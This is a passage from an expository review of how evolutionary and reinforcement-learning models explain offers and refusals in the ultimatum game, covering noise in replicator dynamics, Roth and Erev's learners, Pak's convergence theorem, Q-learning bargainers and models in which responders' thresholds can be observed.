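| 2 of 4, in the two-offer game | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 7 of 40 | 2.9% | 14.3% |
| 9 of 40 | 3.1% | 11.1% |
| 20 of 40 | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 21 of 40 | 5.0% | 4.8% |

At an offer of 7, proposers would have no reason to offer less until learning had removed four fifths of the group that noise tends to create. In the two-offer game, they would have a reason once learning had removed one third. The two-offer game can therefore withstand much less of the small, steady pressure from low offers, and equal noise among responders is too weak to resist it.

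Van Schoor's working paper *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* gives two reasons why lower offers are easier to sustain. A proposer who undercuts a lower offer has more to lose, and noise pushes the population toward a larger share of responders who insist on that offer. Uniform noise cannot sustain any offer above 20, however noisy the responders are. Responders could therefore keep at most an even split in this model, and they would have to be extremely noisy to keep that much.

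This analysis reduces eighty shares to two, so van Schoor checked the approximation for an offer of 7 with equal noise. He held one population fixed in a random configuration and let the other adapt, 650 times for each population. The share of the adapting population that ended up at 7 depended overwhelmingly on the fixed population's share at 7, and very little on how the rest of that population was distributed. The balance of forces in the two-offer game therefore carries over to the larger game.

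The result for equal noise also depends on which version of the replicator dynamics is used. A second common version divides a strategy's growth by the average payoff in its population. Gale and colleagues report that equal noise then leads to the subgame-perfect outcome, and that the offer stays at 9 only when responders are noisier than proposers.

Van Schoor's model of imitation suggests why. It produces the standard equations only if individuals learn at a speed proportional to the average payoff in their population. At an offer of 7, proposers earn about 33 and responders about 7, so proposers learn nearly five times as fast. Dividing by the average payoff removes this advantage. Even with equal noise, the standard version therefore includes a large difference between the two sides, and anyone who also assumes that responders are noisier or slower has to justify the combined difference.

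### Chance in finite populations

These calculations treat both populations as infinitely large, so chance events cancel out. In a finite population, the group of responders who insist on the usual offer grows and shrinks by chance. If it becomes too small, proposers start to offer less.

That loss is hard to reverse. Once the usual offer has fallen from 9 to 8, a responder who insists on 9 earns almost nothing, so learning keeps such responders rare. A proposer has no reason to offer 9 either. The higher offer could return only if many agents changed together. Chance therefore lowers offers much more easily than it raises them, which fits the expectation that offers will reach the minimum in the ultralong run.

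Whether the higher offers last depends on the size of the population. Van Schoor simulated agents who occasionally copy another member of their population and are more likely to copy those who earn more. Each population needed well over a million agents before the results reliably resembled those of the infinite model. In populations of the size he considers reasonable for the evolution of customs, the offer ended at or near the minimum. This weakens the long-run claim more than any argument about noise ratios does, although he accepts that the decline may be too slow for anyone to notice.

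Small populations can keep offers high if payoffs have little influence on who is copied. *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous ultimatum game* (Rand, Tarnita, Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2013) presents such a model, which Akdeniz and van Veelen describe and reproduce. The model has 100 agents, each with an offer and a threshold, both expressed as fractions of the pie. Every agent plays every other agent once in each role. Then a newcomer replaces one agent picked at random.

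The newcomer usually copies an existing agent. The chance that it copies an agent with average payoff π is proportional to exp(*w*π), where *w* is the intensity of selection. If *w* is 10, an agent that earns one unit more than another is about 22,000 times as likely to be copied. If *w* is 1, it is 2.7 times as likely, and if *w* is 0.001, it is 0.1% more likely. With a small probability, the newcomer copies nobody and draws both its offer and its threshold at random from the whole range.

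When selection is strong, average offers and thresholds stay low. As the selection strength *w* falls, both rise towards one half, passing through the averages that experimenters find among people. Rand and his colleagues looked for the combinations of selection and random replacement that produce those averages.

### Noise that raises thresholds

Akdeniz and van Veelen raise the same objection to this model as to the 1995 one, that random draws from the whole range push thresholds up by construction. When *w* is zero, payoffs have no effect, and thresholds average one half because that is the midpoint of the range. A modeller can produce any average between the result of strong selection and one half by choosing *w*.

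They reran the model with small local changes. A newcomer now moves its parent's offer or threshold up or down by at most 0.1, within the range from 0 to 1. Except near the ends of the range, a rise and a fall are equally likely. Average offers and thresholds dropped markedly, and selection had to be much weaker to bring them up to the human averages. With *w* at 1 or 10, they stayed below those averages even when every newcomer changed.

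Some of the original effect survived. Under strong selection, proposers still offered visibly more than the average threshold, which reduced the risk of rejection by an unusually demanding responder. One would expect this if proposers lose more from mistakes than responders do. With draws from the whole range, offers were hardly above the average threshold, which is evidence that the direction of the noise produced the earlier result.

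Very weak selection also produces averages that describe almost no actual population. When *w* and the probability of a random change are both 0.001, nearly all agents have the same offer and the same threshold at any given time, but both values drift across the whole range. Almost half of the time, thresholds are above offers and agents refuse nearly everything. The long-run average can match a human average even though the populations that produce it look nothing like a group of people.

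Akdeniz and van Veelen also reran the 1995 model with small local changes. They divide the pie into 50 steps and let noise move a strategy by at most two steps, and again it takes much more noise to reach the same offers. Their case against this model is weaker. They state that without noise almost all starting populations end at the lowest offer and threshold, but in the 1995 calculation a uniform start leads to an offer of 9 without noise, and van Schoor reports the same outcome. In the two-offer game, a third of all starting points also lead to the even split.

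In both games, low offers can disappear before responders have learned to accept them. From a uniform start in the 1995 model, equal noise lowers the offer from 9 to 7, whereas the objection is that noise lifts offers from the minimum. The direction of the noise helps to explain why offers stay at 7 while low offers keep appearing, but not why offers were well above the minimum in the first place.

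Akdeniz and van Veelen also suggest that the 1995 paper overlooked the possibility of several resting points for the same noise level, but the 1,600 starting points show that it did not. Their new calculations do add an example with equal, fixed noise. With a noise rate of 0.05 and a pie of 50, the usual offer can settle at 7.5, 8.5 or 9.5. At the higher rates they tried, there is only one resting point.

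Noise rates in the two papers are not directly comparable, because Akdeniz and van Veelen rescale payoffs so that the whole pie is worth 1 instead of 40, which makes learning about forty times weaker relative to noise. A rate of 0.05 on their scale is roughly twenty times as noisy as the noisiest of the 1995 runs with fixed noise, and the resting points they show for small local changes use rates of 0.25 or more. These runs show that the direction of heavy noise matters a great deal, but they are much weaker evidence about slight noise, which the 1995 claim was about.

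Van Schoor partly answered the charge of bias by changing the noise so that half of the affected agents went straight to 20, the fair split, while the other half still chose uniformly. The average strategy that noise introduces fell only from 20.5 to 20.25, but with a noise rate of 0.1 in both populations, the final offer was 9 if only proposers had the preference for 20, 6 if only responders had it, and 7 if both did.

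A responder who insists on 20 earns almost nothing when the usual offer is below 10, so learning soon removes her. The half of the noise that a population with a preference for 20 puts on that number therefore has little effect. Gale and colleagues had similarly put up to 95% of the noise in both populations on 20, with almost no effect on the outcome. The outcome depends on how noise distributes responders among thresholds at or below the usual offer. When van Schoor shifted that distribution towards 8, an offer of 8 became stable under conditions where uniform noise could not sustain it.

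The objection is still partly right. Noise has to keep enough responders at the highest threshold that proposers still meet, and uniform noise does this by assumption. Small local changes probably do it less well. A responder at that threshold who moves up a step earns almost nothing and soon disappears, and few responders are above her to move down and replace her. All these models also predict that lower thresholds are more common than higher ones, which is not true of the thresholds people choose in experiments.

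### Sources of noise in a machine learner

The noise in the 1995 model comes from agents who learn a habit suited to another game. A computer program that learns to bargain can behave irregularly for several reasons, and according to these models, these reasons should have different effects.

One is exploration, in which the program occasionally tries a random action to learn its payoff. This counts as noise because it steadily adds behaviour that was not selected for its payoff. Exploring proposers make low offers, which teach responders to accept them, while exploring responders sometimes refuse. If both sides explore equally, the closest comparison is the runs with equal noise, which end at 7 or at the minimum depending on the version of the dynamics. Reducing exploration by the same proportion on both sides would not change the ratio. Stopping it early could preserve whatever readiness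 to refuse was left, as in the runs without noise.

The program's initial settings differ in that they affect it only once. They correspond to the starting point, which in the 1,600 runs determined the final offer whenever responders began with a threshold of 10 or less. Two groups of programs with the same learning rule could therefore settle on different divisions because they began with different thresholds.

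Training on other tasks is closest to what Gale and colleagues had in mind. A program might learn to refuse poor offers in negotiations where refusal brings a better one, and then do the same in the ultimatum game. If it continues to train on both, the other negotiations keep causing it to refuse offers, and their rules determine which ones. If it has finished training on the other negotiations, they only determine how it behaves when it starts learning the ultimatum game. Uniform noise would be a poor description of this training in either case.

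Small random errors in adjusting a threshold would be more like the local changes in Akdeniz and van Veelen's reruns, and would probably support lower offers than random draws from the whole range would. The number of learners also matters. A few dozen programs that learn by copying one another would be far fewer than the million or more agents that van Schoor needed, so chance alone might lower their offers.

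## Reinforcement learners that know only their own payoffs

A reinforcement learner needs to know only its own payoffs, whereas agents in the population models copy one another and so must see what others in their role do. It repeats actions that have earned it good payoffs and gradually drops the rest. In *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, Roth and Erev (1995) used such learners to model laboratory bargaining, and most of their simulated proposers kept making offers well above the minimum for thousands of rounds. Other reinforcement learners are certain to reach the minimal offer eventually. The outcome depends on what exactly the responder learns, whether low offers keep arriving, and whether the responder gives weight to later rounds.

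### Weights that grow with payoffs

In Roth and Erev's basic rule, a player gives each strategy a weight. After a round, the player adds its payoff to the weight of the strategy it used and leaves the other weights alone. If the weights are *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, the chance of using strategy *k* in the next round is

*q*ₖ / (*q*₁ + … + *q*ₙ).

Roth and Erev chose this rule because it reproduces two regularities that psychologists have found in people and animals. Choices that led to good outcomes become more likely, and learning is fast at first and slow later. Learning slows because the sum of the weights keeps growing. A payoff of 5 changes behaviour a lot when the weights add up to 10, but hardly at all when they add up to 10,000.

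The rule asks very little of the player. A proposer need not know what the responder earns or what else she would have accepted.

In the simulations, the players divide a pie of 10, with offers and thresholds from 1 to 9. (Roth and Erev describe the proposer's choice as a demand, so their demand of 9 is an offer of 1.) The responder has one weight for each threshold, not a separate set for each offer she might face. Her earnings are added only to the weight of the threshold she used, even if other thresholds would have earned her the same.

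### Three rounds by hand

Suppose each player starts with equal weights on nine strategies, and these weights add up to 10. Each strategy then has a weight of 1.11 and an 11.1% chance of being chosen.

In round 1, the proposer offers 1 and the responder's threshold is 3. She refuses, so both earn nothing and no weight changes. The proposer learns nothing from the refusal itself, but he misses the 5 units of weight he would have gained by offering her 5, while she misses only the 1 unit she would have gained by accepting.

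In round 2, he offers 5 and her threshold is still 3, so she accepts and each earns 5. He adds 5 to the weight of that offer, which becomes 6.11 out of a total of 15. The chance that he will offer 5 rises from 11.1% to 40.7%, and the chance that he will offer 1 falls to 7.4%. The chance that she will set a threshold of 3 also rises to 40.7%, although any threshold from 1 to 5 would have earned her the same.

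In round 3, he offers 1 again, and she happens to use a threshold of 1. She accepts and adds 1 to that threshold's weight, which becomes 2.11 out of a total of 16. The chance that she uses it next time rises from 7.4% to 13.2%, but she is still almost three times as likely to use a threshold of 3.

The proposer earns 9 in round 3, which makes him much more likely to offer 1 again. Over many rounds, what he learns depends on how often low offers succeed. If responders' thresholds are evenly spread, only one responder in nine accepts an offer of 1. The table gives the average payoff from each strategy when the other player is equally likely to use any of their nine strategies.

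| Offer or threshold | Proposer's average payoff from this offer | Responder's average payoff from this threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 4.89 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 4.67 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 4.33 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 3.89 |
| 6 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| 8 | 1.78 | 1.89 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A proposer who offers 1 earns little more than a third of what he earns by offering 5, but a responder with a threshold of 3 earns only 7% less than one with a threshold of 1. Proposers therefore abandon the lowest offers before responders have learned to accept them, as in Gale and colleagues' model. Roth and Erev give this explanation and note the similarity.

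### Ten rounds in four countries

The bargaining data come from experiments in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States. Pairs divided 1,000 tokens, and players kept the same role for ten rounds but faced a different opponent in each. They learned only the results of their own negotiations. In round 1, proposers in all four countries most often asked to keep 500 tokens. In round 10, 500 was still the most common demand in the United States and Slovenia, but the most common demand in Israel had risen to 600, and demands in Japan clustered at 550 and 600. Demands in the four countries had diverged with experience, and in no country were they close to the subgame-perfect demand of at least 995.

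The experimenters also ran a market game in the same countries. Several buyers, usually nine, bid for an object worth 1,000 tokens to each of them and nothing to the seller, who could accept or refuse the highest bid. As in the ultimatum game, subgame-perfect play gives nearly everything to one side, here the seller, but other Nash equilibria allow any price. The first bids varied widely, but by round 10, between almost 40% and over 70% of bids, depending on the country, were at the highest feasible prices.

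The third game is the full version of the best-shot game. Each player chooses how many units of the public good to provide, at $0.82 each, and both players' benefits depend on the larger of the two amounts. In the subgame-perfect outcome, the first mover provides nothing and the second provides four units. When players knew each other's payoffs, every first mover learned before round 10 to provide nothing. When they knew only their own payoffs, play moved in the same direction more slowly.

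Roth and Erev estimated starting weights from the first two rounds of each experiment, then let ten simulated proposers and ten responders learn with changing partners. The most common demand typically rose from 5 to 6 within about four rounds in the Israeli simulations, but typically stayed at 5 for more than 1,000 rounds in the Slovenian ones.

Keeping 6 paid better than keeping 5 in both countries from the start. In the first two rounds, Israeli responders refused only one of the 17 demands close to 6. These demands earned about 5.6 on average, while demands close to 5 earned 4.5. The Slovenian averages were 5.0 and 4.0. But Slovenian proposers asked for about 5 three times as often as for about 6, compared with only 1.3 times as often for Israeli proposers. The simulated Slovenian proposers therefore had to overcome a much stronger tendency to ask for 5.

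The fit is weaker for Japan. Only about 16% of the Japanese simulations had a most common demand above 5 by round 10, whereas the real players had reached 5.5 and 6. Since the starting weights come from the data, the model cannot explain why people begin by offering half. Because ultimatum offers changed so little in ten rounds, a model without learning would also fit them fairly well. The better evidence for the rule is that it also predicts large changes in the other two games.

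### Why one rule gives different results

In the market game, a buyer earns nothing unless his bid is the highest. The simulated markets had ten buyers and eleven possible prices. If all of them bid at random, a bid of half the object's value has less than a 0.5% chance of being the highest, even counting ties. High bids therefore gain most of the weight, and as they become more common, medium bids stop earning money too. Within 100 rounds the highest price was the most common one in every simulation, whichever country's data it started from. Because the experimenters had announced the winning price, Roth and Erev let every buyer add weight to the winning bid, so these buyers use slightly more information than their own payoffs.

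A first mover in the best-shot game risks little by providing nothing. As in the two-choice version, providing nothing earns about as much as contributing even if only one second mover in nine responds with four units. In the simulations of players who knew only their own payoffs, about a fifth of second movers responded this way. That was enough to raise the chance of a first mover providing nothing from 33% to about 86% in 100 rounds.

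A proposer in the ultimatum game risks much more. If he cuts his offer from 5 to 1, he gains 4 when the responder accepts and loses 5 when she refuses. The cut pays only if more than five in nine responders accept it, and responders learn to accept low offers too slowly to reach that share before proposers stop making them.

### The case for the intermediate term

Roth and Erev compare three variants of the rule. In the first, a player permanently drops any strategy whose chance of being chosen falls below 1%. In the second, a player gives 5% of each payoff to neighbouring strategies, so that strategies close to a successful one always keep some chance. The third adds forgetting by multiplying all weights by 0.999 after each round. This stops the sum of the weights from growing beyond about 1,000 times the average payoff, so learning never slows to a stop.

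When they started from random weights, the three variants behaved similarly until about round 10,000. After 100,000 rounds, the minimal offer of 1 was the most common offer in 5 of 100 runs of the first variant and in about as many of the second. With forgetting, the most common offer was 2 in 80 runs and 1 in 12. Five runs with forgetting continued to a million rounds, and all five ended at the minimal offer.

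So the variants make opposite predictions about the very long run, and the experiments do not show which is right. Roth and Erev argue that this matters little, because "we live and die in the intermediate term". In their analogy, even if erosion eventually turns every coast into a sandy beach, people who live there now will want to know which cliffs are granite. None of the annual labour markets Roth had studied went even fifty rounds without changing enough to become a different game. Once learning is very slow, weak forces that the model leaves out may also decide the outcome.

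A longer experiment supports them for human players. In *Learning (not) to yield*, Avrahami, Güth and colleagues (2013) had 128 students play 100 rounds over a pie of 10, with partners changing at random. Offers averaged 4.97 and thresholds 4.79, and play converged towards equal shares except in a short phase at the end. Learning only partly explains this, since 48 students chose 5 in every round. The students played in groups of four proposers and four responders, so each pair met about 25 times, and both sides saw each other's choices after every round. Some responders may therefore have refused low offers to protect their group's reputation.

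The argument is weaker for software. A program can play a million rounds of an unchanging game, so the offer it settles on may well depend on whether it forgets old payoffs and keeps experimenting.

### Learning a reply to each offer

Pak (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning in Perfect-Information Games*, proves that a different kind of reinforcement learner does reach the subgame-perfect outcome. Pak's players learn a value for each action at each decision point. In the two-offer game, the responder learns one value for accepting a low offer and another for refusing it. She uses these values only when a low offer arrives, and her earnings from high offers do not affect them.

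One of Pak's examples works like drawing cards from urns. Each action has an urn that initially contains only a wild card, which stands for a random number. Whenever the player takes an action, it adds a card to that action's urn with the payoff written on it. To make a decision, the player draws one card from the urn of each available action, takes the action with the highest number, and puts the cards back. The wild cards become less likely to be drawn as the urns fill up, but they are never removed, so the player occasionally tries every action again.

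Suppose a responder has refused four low offers and accepted nine. Her urn for refusing holds four cards marked 0, and her urn for accepting holds nine cards marked 1. Each urn also holds one wild card. She can refuse the next low offer only if she draws a wild card from at least one urn. The chance that she draws none is 4/5 × 9/10, so she accepts at least 72% of the time. With ten times as many payoff cards, she accepts at least 96% of the time. The proposer's urn for low offers then fills up with 3s, while his urn for high offers contains only 2s, so he switches to low offers.

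Pak proves this for a broad class of learning rules. The main conditions are that a player's errors in valuing an action disappear with experience of that action and do not shrink without it. Players then try every action infinitely often, and the probability of subgame-perfect play approaches one. The theorem covers finite games in which players see all earlier moves, as long as no two outcomes are equally good for one player but not for another. The forty-offer game meets this condition if we remove the offer of 40, because that offer leaves the proposer with nothing whether the responder accepts or refuses.

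Pak reports that Jehiel and Samet, and Laslier and Walliser, had already proved convergence for particular rules of this kind. Jehiel and Samet's players take the action with the highest value, except that they choose at random with a small, fixed probability. Occasional random refusals do not prevent the subgame-perfect outcome in the two-offer game, because well over two thirds of low offers are still accepted.

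These results hold only if players keep trying every action. If a proposer permanently stops making low offers after a few refusals, the responder never learns that accepting them is better. In Pak's simulations of 1,000 small games with random payoffs, learners that never explored got stuck on inferior actions.

A steady supply of low offers is not enough to end the even split, which can last in Gale and colleagues' model with noise even though low offers keep appearing there. Pak's responder differs because she acts on everything she has learned about low offers, however rarely they come. If she receives 1,000 high offers between two low ones, her values for accepting and refusing a low offer stay the same. Over those 1,000 high offers in the two-offer game, a learner with Roth and Erev's rule would add 2,000 units of weight to whichever thresholds she happened to be using, so the single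 unit she gains from accepting a low offer would then make almost no difference.

The theorem gives no limit on how long convergence takes. It also assumes that players care only about the current round, which rules out refusing an offer now to get a better one later.

### Q-learning between the same two players

Q-learning, a standard algorithm in artificial intelligence, can take later rounds into account. The learner keeps a table with a row for each state, meaning each situation it can recognise, and a column for each action. The entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing well afterwards. After each round, the learner updates the entry it used:

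new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − η) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + η × (reward + γ × highest entry for the next state).

The learning rate η determines how quickly new experience replaces old. The discount factor γ determines how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten rounds away counts about 35% as much as one now. The learner usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability it picks one at random.

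Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, had two Q-learners repeatedly divide a pie of 1, taking turns as the proposer. Offers and thresholds can each be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8. The state is the previous round's offer and threshold, so there are nine states. Each learner's only reward is its own share. Each learner acts at random 1% of the time, and the researchers measured the outcome after 100 million rounds.

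With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, most pairs ended up with offers and thresholds of 0.5. The rest settled on 0.3, and 0.8 almost disappeared.

The combinations that lead to refusals took about 60,000 rounds to die out. The remaining pairs agreed on either 0.5 or 0.3. When a proposer offered 0.5 to a responder who would accept 0.3, he soon discovered he could offer less. The responder could reverse this by raising her threshold to 0.5. She then earned nothing for one round, but the proposer's next state included her new threshold. After a refused offer of 0.3, more than 70% of moves led straight to an accepted offer of 0.5.

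A simple calculation shows when such a refusal pays. Suppose that the responder keeps her role and the proposer gives in after one refusal. She gives up 0.3 now and gains 0.2 in every later round, so refusing is worthwhile if

0.2γ / (1 − γ) > 0.3, that is, if γ > 0.6.

If the low offer is *l* instead of 0.3, the limit is 2*l*. Two of the simulation results fit this well. Zheng and colleagues found the two outcomes about equally common with a discount factor of 0.6 and a low offer of 0.3, and with a discount factor of 0.9 and a low offer of 0.45. The agreement may be partly luck, since real pairs of learners switch roles and proposers do not always give in immediately.

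The other combinations of learning rate and discount factor show where the even split fails to emerge.

| Learning rate | Discount factor | Outcome with a low offer of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Mostly the even split, otherwise accepted offers of 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Accepted offers of 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | No stable pattern, with many offers of 0.5 to responders who would accept 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Responders accept any offer, and proposers choose almost at random |

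Short-sighted learners with a low learning rate reach the lowest available offer, as Pak's theorem suggests for players who care only about the current round. With a high learning rate, the latest payoff overwrites most of what the learner knew, so proposers often offer more than they need to.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that self-interest is enough to produce fairness. Their simulations support this for two players who meet repeatedly, but refusing an offer is no longer weakly dominated when it raises the next one. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about the standard ultimatum game, in which strangers meet once. They also do not reproduce the refusals that experimenters observe, because the learners accept almost every offer once their behavior has settled.

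The result holds whether the two learners keep fixed roles or draw them at random. It also holds in a row of 50 learners who each play two neighbours and keep a separate table for each, where more than 80% of choices are fair. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe a version on a two-dimensional grid, in which learners raise, lower or keep their current offers and thresholds. Fairness was again greater when learners valued both past experience and future rewards. Zheng, Ou and colleagues concede that other learning models may produce the same patterns, and that there have been too few direct experimental tests.

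### A proposer who cannot see the threshold

*Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of simulations with fixed roles in which the proposer's state contains only his own last offer, while the responder still sees both players' previous choices. When neither learner had any reward for fairness, both settled on 0.3. With the same learning rate and discount factor, learners had reached the even split about 85% of the time when both could see both previous choices.

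The proposer in this version still loses money when the responder refuses, but he cannot learn to make one offer after a refusal of 0.3 and another after an acceptance, because both cases look the same to him. A single refusal is then much less likely to bring a better offer in the next round, so the responder has little reason to refuse. Patience alone was therefore not enough to produce the even split, because the proposer also had to remember the responder's threshold.

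### Rewards that include fairness

In most of the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, both players receive an extra reward *r* whenever their payoffs are equal. Each agent keeps one table for money and one for fairness, and chooses according to a weighted sum of the two, with weight ω on fairness and 1 − ω on money. If these agents settle on an even split, the result cannot show that fairness emerges from self-interest, because they are already rewarded for equal payoffs.

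With *r* at 0.2 and a fairness weight of 0.2, the outcome is much the same as for selfish learners. At a weight of 0.5, proposers offer half except when they explore, but most responders lower their threshold to 0.3. At 0.8, proposers still offer half, and most responders go back to a threshold of 0.5.

This reversal makes sense because payoffs are also equal when both players get nothing. A responder who refuses 0.3 loses 0.3 × (1 − ω) in money and gains 0.2 × ω in fairness. The two amounts are equal when the weight ω is 0.6. Below that weight, she would rather accept the occasional low offer that a proposer makes while exploring, and above it she would rather refuse.

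Zhang and colleagues also gave the fairness reward to the responder alone, leaving the proposer selfish and unable to see her threshold. With a large enough reward and weight, he learned to offer half. This responder prefers to refuse a low offer when it arrives, so she does not have to bind herself in advance or hope for better offers later. The proposer learns this preference from the money he loses each time she refuses.

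## When a responder's threshold can be observed

When the same two Q-learners play repeatedly, a responder can gain more than it loses by refusing an offer, because the proposer learns to offer more. Refusing can also benefit responders that never meet the same proposer twice, provided that the next proposer can learn what they accept. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, show that low thresholds then die out. The population moves towards the kind of split that a responder able to commit would seek, even though no agent plans ahead.

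### The cost of a known acceptance

Their simulated population has 100 agents. Each has an offer and a threshold, both fractions of the pie, and plays about 50 rounds in each role before a new generation replaces it. Agents that earn more leave more successors, and each successor copies its parent's two numbers with a random change of at most 0.005. The copying can represent either inheritance or imitation.

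Whenever a responder accepts an offer, a fixed fraction of the population finds out. A proposer offers her his usual amount or the lowest amount he knows she has accepted, whichever is smaller. One time in ten, a proposer also lowers his usual offer by a random amount of up to 0.1, which tests whether the responder would accept less.

Suppose the usual offer is 0.4 and a proposer offers 0.32. If the responder accepts, she earns 0.32 now, but every later proposer who has heard about it offers her 0.32 instead of 0.4. She loses 0.08 each time, so four such meetings cancel the 0.32 she gained. If she has 25 rounds left as a responder, she can expect four such meetings once 16% of the population hears about each accepted offer.

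When nobody hears about accepted offers, average offers and thresholds stay close to zero. As the fraction of players who hear about them grows, both averages rise towards one half, with thresholds slightly below offers. More rounds per generation have the same effect, because a known acceptance can then hurt the responder in more rounds.

Thresholds rise in this model because of information about them, but they stop at one half largely because of an assumption. Nowak and colleagues allow only agents whose offer and threshold add up to no more than 1, so an agent that insists on 0.6 as a responder can offer at most 0.4 as a proposer. They justify this by saying that agents should not regard the proposer's role as the worse one. But if offers and thresholds end up nearly equal, the rule keeps both from going much above one half. In a note, they say that without the rule, perfect knowledge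 of thresholds would push offers up to almost the whole pie.

### Information in the two-offer game

Nowak and colleagues also analyse a game with only a high and a low offer, in which every agent plays both roles. Some agents offer high and accept only high offers, while others offer high but would accept a low one. The two types earn the same as long as nobody offers low, so occasional low offers are enough to favour the type that accepts them. This eventually ends high offers, as in Gale and colleagues' model when only proposers are noisy.

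Suppose that proposers who normally offer high give slightly less, by an average amount *a*, to a responder who would accept a low offer. In a population where everyone offers high, agents who insist on a high offer now earn *a* more per round as responders than agents who would accept less, instead of earning the same. Selection therefore favours insisting, however small *a* is.

The same change can be worked out for the game over 4 units, with *x* again the share of proposers who offer high. A responder who would accept a low offer gains 1 unit whenever she receives one, which happens with probability 1 − *x*, and loses *a* whenever she meets a proposer who normally offers high. Refusing pays better when

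*ax* > 1 − *x*.

If *a* is 0.1, this holds once about 91% of proposers offer high. At the stable point that Gale and colleagues' model reaches when responders are ten times noisier than proposers, only 0.12% of offers are low, so a reduction of just over a thousandth of a unit would be enough. In their model, only noise among responders counteracts the slow rise in willingness to accept, but when proposers are even slightly informed, payoffs counteract it too.

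A population that starts with low offers can still keep making them, since an agent that insists on a high offer earns little among proposers who never make one. Nowak and colleagues consider a population containing only agents who make and accept low offers and agents who make and insist on high offers. They calculate that if the high offer is 0.4 of the pie and *a* is 0.1, the low-offer type takes over only if it starts with more than 70% of the population, compared with 60% without information.

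This shift matters less than the fact that information stops the drift. Even without information, the insisting type wins from more than half of the starting mixtures, but a population of insisting agents can gradually drift into one of accepting agents, and low offers then spread. Nowak and colleagues conclude that random disturbances will favour the high offer in the long run, whereas Gale and colleagues expected such disturbances to favour the subgame-perfect outcome.

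### From no observation to full observation

Akdeniz and van Veelen build a more general version that does not specify how proposers find out a threshold. With probability *s*, the proposer sees the responder's threshold before making an offer; otherwise the proposer knows nothing about the responder. Each agent has three traits: the offer it makes when uninformed, the highest threshold it will match when informed, and its own threshold as a responder.

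Akdeniz and van Veelen drop the rule that an agent's offer and threshold cannot add up to more than 1. They also let a proposer who knows the responder's threshold offer more than his usual amount, which Nowak and colleagues ruled out. A responder with an unusually high threshold can therefore gain from being seen, as well as avoid the penalty for accepting too little. All three traits change in small local steps, so random draws from the whole range cannot be raising the thresholds.

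| | Threshold never seen (*s* = 0) | Threshold always seen (*s* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Offer when uninformed** | Low, a little above the average threshold | Never used, so it drifts and averages 0.5 |
| **Highest threshold matched** | Never used, so it drifts and averages 0.5 | High, a little above the average threshold |
| **Responder's own threshold** | Low | High |

At *s* = 0, when proposers cannot see thresholds, the responder faces a fixed offer and does best to accept anything positive. At *s* = 1, the proposer sees a fixed threshold and does best to match it, as long as that leaves him something. Akdeniz and van Veelen describe the two cases as mirror images. An idealized committer in the responder's role would work out the proposer's best reply and take 39 of the 40 units. The agents here don't reason this way, but they come close to the same division because responders with higher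 thresholds have more successors. Noise keeps the responders' share somewhat below 39, just as it keeps offers above zero at *s* = 0.

Between these extremes, a high threshold gets a responder better offers from informed proposers but can make her refuse offers from uninformed ones. Suppose that *s* is 0.3, uninformed proposers offer 0.2, and informed ones will match any threshold up to 0.5. A responder with a threshold of 0.1 gets 0.1 from informed proposers and 0.2 from the rest, or 0.17 on average. With a threshold of 0.2, she gets 0.2 from everyone. With a threshold of 0.3, she gets 0.3 from informed proposers but refuses the offers of the other 70%, so her average falls to 0.09.

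So thresholds climb quickly towards the usual offer. They would stop there if the usual offer stayed fixed, but it rises too, because thresholds are not all the same.

### Better offers for strangers

When thresholds in a population are evenly spread between 0.1 and 0.3, the best offer to a responder the proposer knows nothing about is 0.3, which everyone accepts. If observation has raised the range to between 0.3 and 0.5, his best offer to every such responder is 0.5, which earns him 0.5 for certain. An offer of 0.4 would leave him 0.6 if accepted, but half of responders would refuse it, so he would earn 0.3 on average.

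Responders who have never been observed therefore also get higher offers, because others developed higher thresholds while proposers could see those thresholds. These offers make it safer to raise a threshold a little further. Akdeniz and van Veelen emphasise that observation can be rare and imperfect. Somewhat better offers on average for agents with higher thresholds can be enough to move the whole population to sizeable offers.

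Uninformed offers become less predictable when proposers observe thresholds very often. In the simulations, the average uninformed offer always stayed above the average threshold for *s* up to 0.7. At *s* = 0.8 and above, proposers made uninformed offers so rarely that selection had little effect on them, and the average offer sometimes fell below the average threshold.

Each agent's threshold is fixed for life in this model, so a responder cannot show a high threshold and then accept less. The model therefore assumes a commitment that is hard to undo and tests only whether it benefits the responder. Pak's learners choose a reply to each offer after seeing it, so they have no fixed threshold for a proposer to observe.

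### Thresholds that people choose

Akdeniz and van Veelen turn to observation because they think that models without it cannot explain human behaviour. They test the alternative that people want only money but make mistakes, using an idea from the economists McKelvey and Palfrey. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better strategies more often than worse ones, but not always. In the usual version, the probability of choosing a strategy is proportional to

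exp(λ × expected payoff),

where each player's expected payoff takes the other players' mistakes into account. If λ is 0, players choose at random, and as λ grows, their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium. Several kinds of noisy learning lead to such an equilibrium, including one in which agents pick what looks best but misjudge payoffs slightly.

One way to apply this to the ultimatum game is to let the responder decide after she sees the offer. With the pie set to 1, she accepts an offer *x* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λ*x*)). If λ is 8, she accepts an offer of 0.1 about 69% of the time and an offer of 0.2 about 83% of the time. She has nothing to gain or lose from an offer of zero, so she accepts it half the time. For any positive λ, she is more likely to accept a positive offer than to refuse it.

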